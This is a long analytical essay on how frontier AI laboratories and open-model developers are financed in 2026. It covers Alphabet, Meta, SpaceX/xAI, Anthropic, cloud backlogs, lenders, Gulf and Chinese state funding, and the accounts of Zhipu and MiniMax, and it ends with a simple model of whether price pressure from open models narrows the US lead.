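
Alphabet's capital spending was $9.1 billion more than the cash its operations produced. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company more than covered this gap by selling $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes. Its plan for the year required another $63 billion to $73 billion of capital spending in the fourth quarter. If operations produced the same cash as before, the gap that quarter would be $21 billion to $31 billion.

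Analysts expected the shortfalls to last until the quarter ending September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Alphabet also has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

Meta's gap was $2.1 billion, and it held $82.5 billion in cash and securities. It planned capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026 and, according to Hindustan Times, was trying to raise as much as $95 billion in October.

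Investors therefore affect how fast these companies can build, but much less than they affect OpenAI. Alphabet would have had to cut capital spending by 18% to stay within its third-quarter cash flow, and Meta by 6%. OpenAI would have had to cut its operating costs by about half to stay within its revenue. Most of Alphabet's capital spending is probably not for training Gemini, since it also serves search, advertising and cloud customers, so Google could cut spending on those first.

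Lower model prices could still hurt Google through its cloud business, because Anthropic is a large customer. According to its October prospectus, Anthropic had committed to pay Google's cloud at least $114.5 billion by July 2033, an average of about $3.9 billion a quarter. That average is 13% of Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue but only 3% of Alphabet's. Losing the money would hurt Google but wouldn't force it to stop training. A fall in advertising would threaten its research budget much more than a fall in model prices, so Google would probably keep funding training if model prices fell.

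### Anthropic's rent helps fund a rival

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026. The AI business used $14 billion more cash than it brought in during 2025, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. xAI was then still a separate company with its own investors and lenders. Tunguz writes in *spacex s1 analysis* that Starlink, the satellite-internet business, funds the whole company, but Starlink's 2025 operating profit of $4.4 billion could not have covered the AI business's shortfall that year.

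The AI business kept losing money after the merger. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the business lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $7.7 billion on capital investment. SpaceX's cash fell by $8.9 billion that quarter, and its debt stood at $29.1 billion. It then raised about $86 billion by listing its shares in June.

SpaceX's AI business has since come to rely mainly on renting out computing, which brought in most of its $7.56 billion in third-quarter revenue (CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). Its first-quarter revenue was $818 million (Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026). The unit made a third-quarter operating profit of $431 million, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier (The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*).

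Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest compute customer. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that one customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. SpaceX did not name the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic. That is about half of Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter. It also nearly equals what Anthropic spent on short-term computing, so SpaceX may have supplied most of that expensive capacity.

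Without this rent, the AI business would have made a large loss, so Anthropic is helping to pay for Grok, a competitor to Claude. Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Three months at that rate would equal 57% of SpaceX's $16.4 billion in AI capital spending in the third quarter, before subtracting the cost of running the computers.

Chips that are running Claude can't also train Grok, but Morningstar describes the capacity SpaceX rented out as dormant. If it was, the rental gave SpaceX money for new chips and did little to slow its research.

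The arrangement may not survive a fall in model prices. Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027. If it left and nobody took its place, SpaceX would have far more chips for Grok but far less money to replace them. Grok's development might speed up for a year or so and then slow down.

The plans also require much more money than SpaceX now earns. Analysts cited by Gerut expect its capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, so he could support xAI for longer than an ordinary chief executive. But he would still need money from tenants, lenders or new shareholders. xAI's funding would probably shrink if laboratories' sales fell, even though its owner has other businesses.

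### When suppliers invest in their customers

Cloud and chip companies often pay for training by buying shares in a laboratory that then buys from them. For example, a cloud company with spare computers might buy shares in a laboratory, which would then rent those computers.

1. The cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in a laboratory.
2. The laboratory spends the $10 billion on renting the cloud company's computers.
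3. The cloud company records $10 billion of sales. Chips, electricity and staff for the work cost it $6 billion.
4. The cloud company now owns $10 billion of shares and has $6 billion less cash.

The other $4 billion went from the cloud company to the laboratory and back. The only outside money was the $6 billion, which the cloud company took from its other businesses or borrowed. But the laboratory got computing that cost $6 billion to provide, so a circular deal can fund a real training run.

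A supplier can invest on terms that a fund would refuse. If the shares turn out to be worth $7 billion, a fund that paid $10 billion for them loses $3 billion, while the cloud company still gains $1 billion. This advantage disappears when computing is scarce, because the cloud company could have rented the same computers to somebody else for $10 billion.

Nvidia has an even larger advantage, since it keeps roughly 75 cents of each sales dollar after production costs. If a $10 billion investment came back entirely as extra chip orders, it would cost Nvidia only $2.5 billion. Nvidia bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Much of that money won't return to Nvidia, because Anthropic also uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

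Anthropic's arrangements with the three big cloud companies are much less circular than the example. Hindustan Times reports how much Amazon and Google had invested and promised by October. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion. The minimum purchases in the table come from Anthropic's October prospectus, and the table excludes the private placement that accompanied its share sale.

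| Supplier | Invested and promised | Anthropic's minimum purchases | Investment as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $33bn | $110.0bn by April 2036 | 30% |
| Google | Up to $43bn | $114.5bn by July 2033 | 38% |
| Microsoft | Up to $5bn | $44.9bn by May 2033 | 11% |

Even if Anthropic spent every invested dollar with the company that provided it, it would need to get at least 62% of the money for each contract elsewhere. Some of the promised investment also depends on conditions, such as performance targets set by Google.

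Anthropic can't easily get out of these contracts. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes Amazon and Google minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing, and can leave only if they seriously break the contract. Microsoft's terms are similar, though Anthropic can also drop capacity Microsoft fails to deliver. The British company Nscale, whose contract is worth up to $44.6 billion, can charge only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Most of the suppliers would therefore keep getting paid if Anthropic's sales fell, as long as Anthropic had the cash.

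OpenAI relies more than Anthropic on investment from its suppliers. Amazon pledged $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion in the $122 billion round that OpenAI completed in March 2026, so suppliers accounted for up to two-thirds of the money. In Anthropic's November fundraising, suppliers provided 22%, and public investors, who don't sell computing, provided the rest.

Money also circulates through longer chains of companies. Google owns shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX. It sells computing capacity to Anthropic and reportedly pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for more. Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX. Google and SpaceX can report sales from these deals, but the payments alone bring no new money into the industry.

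New money comes from advertisers, lenders, share buyers, and customers who use AI in other industries. The analyst Craig Moffett argued that SpaceX needs customers outside the technology industry to support its spending, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX does not say how much it earns from such customers.

If model prices fell, suppliers would have spare computers, which would make it cheaper for them to invest in a laboratory. Investing would also protect their earlier investments by keeping a big customer in business, but the laboratory's shares would be worth less. After a moderate fall in prices, suppliers might well invest more, replacing some of the money that funds withdrew. They could hardly keep doing so if laboratories' sales collapsed, because many suppliers would then be in trouble themselves.

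### Half of the cloud backlog

A cloud company's backlog is the work it has sold but not yet delivered. In autumn 2026, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had a combined backlog of $2.3 trillion, about half of it tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ServerNews's summary of an article in The Register. Earlier that year, The Information had found that about half of a $2 trillion backlog was tied to the two companies, according to TelecomLive's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI*.

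Figures for individual companies roughly agree. Onramp Bitcoin's *July 28, 2026 Weekly Market Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a bitcoin firm, attributes 39% of Google's $514 billion backlog to Anthropic. It attributes about 45% of Microsoft's $627 billion backlog and about half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog to OpenAI. These shares total about $800 billion, or 45% of the three companies' combined backlog. The Google figure may be too high, because it counts $200 billion of orders from Anthropic, whose prospectus gave a minimum of $114.5 billion.

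Jefferies connected the backlog to open models, arguing that after Kimi K3, investors could no longer assume that language models would ever be profitable, and that cloud companies had built data centres expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for them. The first claim goes too far, since Anthropic nearly broke even in the quarter when K3 appeared. The second is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI and Anthropic had ordered well over $1 trillion of computing while their combined annualised revenue was about $108 billion.

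If the laboratories couldn't pay, the cloud companies would still own the computers and could rent some of them to firms that host open models. The cloud companies might have to charge less, though, especially if several laboratories gave up capacity at once.

Suppliers' reported profits would fall as well. When a laboratory's valuation rises, a company that owns shares in it may record the increase as profit without receiving any cash. Jefferies found that annual profits at the four largest cloud companies rose by $222 billion, to $581 billion, in the year to mid-2026. Non-operating income, which includes gains on investments, rose by $224 billion, accounting for the whole increase.

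These gains can reverse. DSHR's Blog (2026) points out that if OpenAI had to sell shares at a lower valuation, its corporate shareholders would have to record losses, which could lower their own share prices. Alphabet already lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter. ABC Color, citing CNBC, attributes the loss to its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic.

A paper loss doesn't take cash out of the business. Google could record a $50 billion loss on Anthropic and still spend the same advertising revenue on training Gemini. The loss matters more to a company that has to sell shares or borrow, because investors and lenders would offer it worse terms.

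The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, according to Yeni Şafak: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and promised revenue would never arrive. The IMF itself warned in April 2026 that a sharp slowdown in AI investment would hurt companies that rely on circular financing, but it thought the effect on financial stability would be modest. Laboratories could lose sales at the same time as the outside funders who might replace that revenue run short of money.

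### What lenders rely on

Lenders to Alphabet or Meta expect to be repaid mainly from advertising revenue, even if a data centre turns out to be a mistake, so lower model prices would hardly change the terms they offer.

Lenders to less diversified companies are taking a bigger risk on the laboratories. Oracle has borrowed and leased heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, which has promised to spend $300 billion with it. In *The AI Industry Is Losing*, published in Where's Your Ed At, Ed Zitron puts Oracle's leases that have not yet started at $260 billion, and he thinks the company's survival depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. Zitron is a harsh critic of the industry, and Oracle also has a profitable software business, but its lenders still have a strong interest in OpenAI's sales.

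A third type of borrower is a new company created only to own chips. In several deals for Anthropic, such a company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to the laboratory. Anthropic gets the computing power without borrowing the money itself, but it owes rent, which repays the lenders. The chipmaker Broadcom promises to cover debt if the rent stops. Hindustan Times reports that the first such deal raised $35 billion, most of it with Broadcom's backing, and that in October Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion.

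Lenders can also divide the risk among themselves. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone were preparing a $60 billion package for Anthropic and other companies, made up of $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. Senior lenders get their money back first. Ignoring interest, if the rent and the sale of the chips brought in only $45 billion, senior lenders would recover everything and junior lenders would get $3 billion, losing 83% of what they lent. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so lenders can't count on selling them for much.

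The argument that investors will fund frontier training applies poorly to ordinary lenders, because they get no share of the payoff from transformative AI. Suppose a lender charges three percentage points more than it could earn on government bonds, and would lose half its money if the borrower defaulted. The loan is worth making only if the chance of default is below about 6% a year. A laboratory that might change the world but has a 20% chance of going bankrupt would be a bad borrower, even though some shareholders would find it attractive.

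Unlike ordinary lenders, holders of convertible notes gain if the laboratory succeeds. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in such notes at the end of June and could draw up to another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. It also had an ordinary $15 billion credit line from banks.

Lenders were still arranging deals for Anthropic three months after Kimi K3's release, when model prices had already fallen. But if prices fell so far that independent laboratories might be unable to pay the rent on their computing, new loans for that computing would probably stop before any other source of money did. Loans already made would still support research for a while, because the chips would already be in place.

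### Governments have other reasons to pay

State-owned investment funds in the Gulf have bought shares in several frontier laboratories. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In February 2026, Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI.

In a July 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, which Wired obtained, Dario Amodei estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion available to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. The memo shows that outside capital mattered to Anthropic even when its sales were growing quickly.

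Gulf funds want both a financial return and a place for their countries in the AI industry. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates reached an agreement with the United States that opened the way for it to import advanced American chips. In return, it promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. A country that spends partly to get access to chips may keep spending when model prices fall, because its budget depends more on oil and on relations with Washington.

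China supports AI through investment funds, bank loans and local subsidies. In January 2025 it set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), which is less than Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. In the same month, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of financing over five years for companies throughout the AI supply chain. Much of this money is likely to go to chips, robots and factories rather than to training frontier models.

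City governments have also invested in individual laboratories. In March 2025, state-backed funds in Hangzhou led a round of more than 1 billion yuan for Zhipu AI. Other local governments subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. China's central government wants an industry that doesn't depend on American technology, so it would have little reason to stop funding it if model prices fell. American export controls may limit Chinese laboratories more than a lack of money does, since the laboratories can't freely buy the best chips.

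The US government has spent very little directly on frontier training. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Those contracts pay for services, so they count as sales and would not automatically make up for revenue lost elsewhere.

Tax rules are worth more, but mainly to profitable companies. A law passed in July 2025 lets businesses deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the first year. At the federal tax rate of 21%, a company that bought $50 billion of chips and had enough taxable profit could cut that year's tax bill by $10.5 billion. It would pay more tax later, because it would have no deductions left for those chips. The rule helps Google and Meta pay for data centres now, but a laboratory with large losses has little tax to postpone.

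A government guarantee for laboratories' debt would be more valuable to OpenAI. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make borrowing for chips cheaper. A guarantee that cut the interest rate on $100 billion of loans by two percentage points would save $2 billion a year. Friar soon withdrew the word, and Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that other American companies would replace any laboratory that failed.

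Sacks's argument would be less convincing if cheap models threatened all the independent laboratories at once and the main beneficiaries were Chinese. The US government might then decide to pay for frontier training for national security reasons. It could easily afford to. Replacing Anthropic's $10.7 billion sales surplus from the first half of 2026 would have taken about 0.3% of federal spending in that period. But laboratories can't plan training runs around money that Congress hasn't approved.

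## Who pays for the open models, and can the price pressure last?

Investors pay for most of the research behind open models. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that publish accounts, covered only about a tenth of their research spending from sales in the first half of 2026. The funding-cut argument depends on such companies continuing to release models close to the frontier, because an ageing free model soon stops limiting what laboratories can charge. In 2026 investors gave them enough money to continue for some time. Several developers have begun charging more, which helps their finances but weakens the price pressure on frontier laboratories.

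### Who finances open models

| Developer | Main sources of money |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Tencent, the battery maker CATL, a Chinese state fund |
| Moonshot | Private investors, including Alibaba and Tencent |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | Shareholders in Hong Kong |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Meta | Advertising |
| Nvidia | Chip sales |
| Mistral | Private investors, led in 2025 by the Dutch company ASML |
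| Reflection AI | Private investors, led in 2025 by Nvidia |

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and first took outside money in mid-2026. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the company raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), about 20 billion of it from Liang himself. In October it raised about 100 billion yuan more ($15 billion), twice its original target, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Together, the two rounds would cover less than seven months of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate.

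Liang has told investors that he puts research ahead of profit and will keep releasing open models. Most outside investors in the first round got no votes and can't sell for five years, so they have little power to make him raise prices. DeepSeek plans to list its shares in early 2027. Bloomberg's analysts, quoted in NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To Raise Over $12 Billion In Tencent-Backed Funding*, question how it will then keep prices low while meeting shareholders' demands for profit.

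Moonshot has so far raised more from investors than it has earned from customers. Soon after launching Kimi K3, it sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. That equals about three and a half years of sales at its August run rate of about $1 billion a year. It then closed another round at a valuation of about $50 billion (The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*), or about 50 times its annual sales, compared with 22 times for Anthropic in November.

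Western open developers had raised less. In September 2025 the French company Mistral, which sells both open and closed models, raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. A month later the American start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build open frontier models. It expected to earn money from large companies and governments that build on its models.

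### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table gives their unaudited results for the first half of the year, with Zhipu's figures converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The results come from ifeng's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026), Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*, MiniMax (2026) and The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*.

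| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142m | $117m |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Gross profit | $38m | $21m |
| Research and development | $317m | $297m |
| Share of research covered by gross profit | 12% | 7% |
| Net loss | $308m | $358m |
| Adjusted net loss | $292m | $293m |

These companies depend on investors far more than Anthropic does, but following the frontier is cheap. Their combined research spending, including salaries, was about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on research compute alone. Investors can therefore sustain the price pressure by spending hundreds of millions of dollars per developer, while the laboratories under pressure spend billions.

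Zhipu and MiniMax both had positive gross margins, so their accounts don't support the claim that Chinese developers charge so little that their losses grow as they gain users. The New York Times reported that claim, according to Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*. MiniMax's adjusted loss grew by $154 million from a year earlier because its research spending rose by $173 million, while its gross profit rose by $17 million.

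Zhipu's gross margin fell from 50% to 26.4%. Most of the fall probably came from a change in what Zhipu sells, rather than from a price war. A year earlier, 85% of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. By 2026, 86.5% came from its API and other cloud services, which are less profitable.

According to its accounts, Zhipu made a gross profit of 252 million yuan on 825 million yuan of cloud revenue and 129 million from installations. That implies a cloud margin of about 15% if the installations cost nothing to provide, or about 31% if they only broke even. Zhipu's listing prospectus put the cloud margin at about zero in early 2025, so it has probably improved. Zhipu says its serving cost per token fell by 80% between January and the end of June.

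Sales have grown quickly since then. Zhipu's run rate reached $1.6 billion in August, or $133 million a month, nearly as much as it had earned in the first half of the year. MiniMax's was $800 million. With Moonshot, their combined run rate was about $3.4 billion, roughly 3% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, based on the mid-2026 figures in NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026*.

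MiniMax can afford to keep losing money for some time. It held $1.32 billion at the end of June and raised about $2.1 billion more in July by selling shares and bonds. Together, these funds would cover almost six years of adjusted losses at the first-half rate. If the loss kept doubling every year, as it has recently, the money would last until mid-2028.

### Some open developers have raised prices

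| Date in 2026 | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February | Zhipu | GLM-5 costs about 50% more on average than GLM-4.7 |
| March | Zhipu | API price rises 20% with GLM-5-Turbo |
| April | Zhipu | Price rises another 10% with GLM-5.1 |
| By June | DeepSeek | A 75% discount on V4 Pro becomes permanent |
| September | Zhipu | Mid-range coding subscription rises from 149 to 538 yuan a month |

After its April price increase, Zhipu charged coding customers nearly as much for cached tokens (text the model has already processed) as Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Zhipu figures come from two UDN articles, *智譜龍蝦大模型GLM-5-Turbo亮相 API價格上調20%* and *與國際大模型價格對標 智譜發布開源模型GLM-5.1提價10%*, and from Ma (2026), *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*.

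DeepSeek limits how far the others can raise prices. When it released V4.1 Flash in September, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell. The Business Times describes a "DeepSeek death zone", in which developers struggle to survive because their models are neither better nor cheaper than DeepSeek's. A developer that needs profits can raise prices only on models that beat DeepSeek's at something customers care about. Zhipu had itself released a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August.

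Moonshot found another way to charge. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Webster and Xu point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that almost every cloud company reselling models already passes that threshold. Companies can still run K3 for their own use without paying, but few have the hardware for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

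Moonshot has asked for up to 30% of hosts' revenue from K3 (The Business Times' *Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*). If Moonshot took 30%, a host that needs to keep $1 per million tokens to cover its costs and make a normal profit would have to charge $1.43. A royalty like this would raise the limit on what frontier laboratories can charge, because their customers' cheapest alternative would cost 43% more.

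Prices for K3 have stayed unusually close together. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* found that the hosts Together AI and Modal charged about the same as Moonshot, and DigitalOcean slightly less. Hosts with different costs would normally undercut one another. The royalty may leave them little room to cut prices, though there is no evidence that Moonshot sets them.

### Withheld weights

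In April 2026 it looked as if the supply of strong open models might end. Alibaba had released three models in a few days without publishing their weights, and Zhipu kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that the companies needed money and that Chinese investors had far less of it than American ones.

The retreat was brief. In August, Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). It planned to ask large hosts for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot had (The Indian Express, *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model*). DeepSeek's two funding rounds, both after April, also make Chinese funding look much less scarce than it did when ChinaTalk wrote.

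Open release has commercial value for a lesser-known developer. Webster and Xu say that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so the company opened later ones to get noticed. Outside hosts can also serve customers Moonshot doesn't have the chips to serve. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a while after K3's launch.

The Chinese government could end this supply by banning the release of powerful models. Xi Jinping said in July that China should encourage open source, but in the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Regulators have reportedly opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot.

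### Giving away one product to sell another

Two products are complements if people use them together, like flights and hotels. When flights to Miami become cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there. In a 2002 essay, *Strategy Letter V*, the programmer Joel Spolsky used this idea to explain why profitable companies paid people to write free software. "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," he wrote. IBM, for example, sold consulting, and customers who got their software for free had more money to spend on it.

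AI models are a complement to the chips Nvidia sells. The company develops its own open models, called Nemotron, and has invested in Reflection. If an open model costs $300 million to develop, Nvidia would recover that cost from $400 million of extra chip sales at its gross margin of roughly 75%. That is about 0.2% of its $216 billion revenue in the year to January 2026.

A cloud company has a weaker motive. If it keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs $1 billion of extra sales to recover the same $300 million. Anyone can host an open model, so some of the new demand goes to competitors. If only a quarter of the new demand reaches the company's cloud, the model has to create $4 billion of demand. Nvidia can profit whichever cloud the customer chooses, as long as that cloud uses Nvidia chips.

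Alibaba has tried to benefit from both free and paid models. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described small models on customers' devices and larger ones in the cloud as complements. On that reasoning, Alibaba gains most by giving away small models and charging for large ones, as it did in April. It can also release a large model and ask other companies that host it for royalties, so that competitors don't keep all the income from hosting it.

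The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek's investors. Tencent wants AI for its own apps, and CATL may want to sell equipment to data centres, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least US$12 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. Both could gain from cheap models even if their DeepSeek shares did badly.

But a cheap open model can reduce chip sales if it replaces a frontier model. Anthropic spent 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. Suppose a customer moves $10 of work from Claude to an open model that does it for $2, and the host spends half of that on computing. Spending on computing falls from $5.50 to $1, so the customer would have to use more than five times as much AI to restore it. Nvidia, which also owns shares in Anthropic, therefore has good reason to want AI used widely, but not to want frontier laboratories to lose the income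 they spend on chips.

A company can quickly change its mind about releasing open models, as Meta did. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to release its Llama models because it didn't make its money by selling access to AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. If a model gives a company an advantage over its competitors, the company has less reason to treat it as a complement and give it away.

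### What open developers learn from frontier laboratories

Open developers learn partly by seeing what works for frontier laboratories. In September 2024 OpenAI showed with o1 that models do better on hard problems when they learn to reason at length before answering, but it kept most of the method secret. DeepSeek matched o1 with R1 four months later. It had to find its own method, but it already knew that one existed, and knowing this saves a laboratory from spending money on ideas that don't work. DeepSeek published its method, so frontier laboratories can learn from open developers too.

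Developers of open models can also train on another model's answers, which is called distillation. They send a large number of questions to a stronger model, discard the bad answers and train their own model to imitate the rest. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The model solved 47% of the questions from a difficult mathematics competition after training by trial and error on problems with known answers, and 72.6% after training on R1's answers instead.

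That experiment shows that distillation works for a small model when the teacher model's developer allows it. It is disputed how much distillation contributed to the leading open models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including 3.4 million collected by Moonshot. In September it also accused Moonshot of secretly sending its customers' requests to Claude, presenting the answers as its own and training on them. NDTV Profit reported that Moonshot had not publicly responded to the second accusation.

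US officials have said that Moonshot stole from Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Moonshot says K3's gains came from architectural changes, and Chinese officials call the accusation unfounded. Anthropic is well placed to detect large-scale copying because it can see the traffic on its own systems. But it also competes with Moonshot, and even a full record of the traffic wouldn't show how much Fable's answers improved K3.

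The 3.4 million exchanges contain little text compared with what a large model is trained on. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion, over 2,000 times as many. So copied answers can't replace most of the training, though they could greatly improve particular skills such as coding.

### Would the lead narrow?

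If followers learn from the leaders, a leader that slows down will eventually slow its followers too. A simple model shows what happens to the lead. Measure progress in months at the frontier's old pace, and let the leader advance *g* months' worth each month. The follower advances *o* through its own research, and copying closes a share *c* of the remaining gap each month. The gap settles at the size where both advance equally fast, which gives

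**follower's lag in months = (*g* − *o*) ÷ (*c* × *g*)**

The figures below are invented, apart from the starting lag of four months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for open models.

| Case | Leader's pace | Follower's own research | Gap closed by copying each month | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0.40 | 15% | 4 months |
| Only the leader loses money | 0.8 | 0.40 | 15% | 3.3 months |
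| Both lose money | 0.8 | 0.32 | 15% | 4 months |
| The leader prevents half the copying | 1.0 | 0.40 | 7.5% | 8 months |
| Starting point, follower copies little | 1.0 | 0.80 | 5% | 4 months |
| The same, and only the leader loses money | 0.8 | 0.80 | 5% | None |

In the second row, the follower keeps its funding but progresses 20% more slowly because the leader gives it less to copy, so the lead narrows only a little. In the last row, the follower relies mostly on its own research, so it catches up completely. Either kind of follower could lag by four months, so we can't infer from the size of the lag how much a slower American frontier would slow Chinese developers.

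Extra funding may not lead to more research while export controls keep Chinese developers short of chips. Zhipu says a shortage of computing power holds back its growth and worsens its service at busy times. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would ease the shortage.

Price pressure could therefore affect the race in several ways:

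- **Everyone slows and the lead stays about the same** if investors withdraw from both sides, or if followers depend almost entirely on copying.
- **The frontier slows and the lead narrows** if American laboratories lose income that nobody replaces, while Chinese developers keep their funding, can buy enough chips and do much of their own research.
- **Neither the pace nor the lead changes much** if investors replace what American laboratories lose.
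- **The lead widens** if open developers run out of money first, or if frontier laboratories find a way to stop distillation.

A general loss of investor confidence would tend to widen the American lead, because Anthropic's sales nearly cover all its costs, while Zhipu and MiniMax need outside money for most of their research. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google have funders with other reasons to pay. If price pressure weakened only the independent American laboratories, the lead might pass to Google rather than to a Chinese company.

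Thorbecke argues in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that open releases serve China by weakening the advantage the United States hopes to gain from its spending, even though the releases don't pay for training. A Chinese funder who shares that aim might accept losses for years. If the American lead shrinks, laboratories in the United States would also give up a larger share of it whenever they delay work out of caution. Anthropic has postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, which would use up about 35% of a four-month lead and about 42% of a 3.3-month lead.
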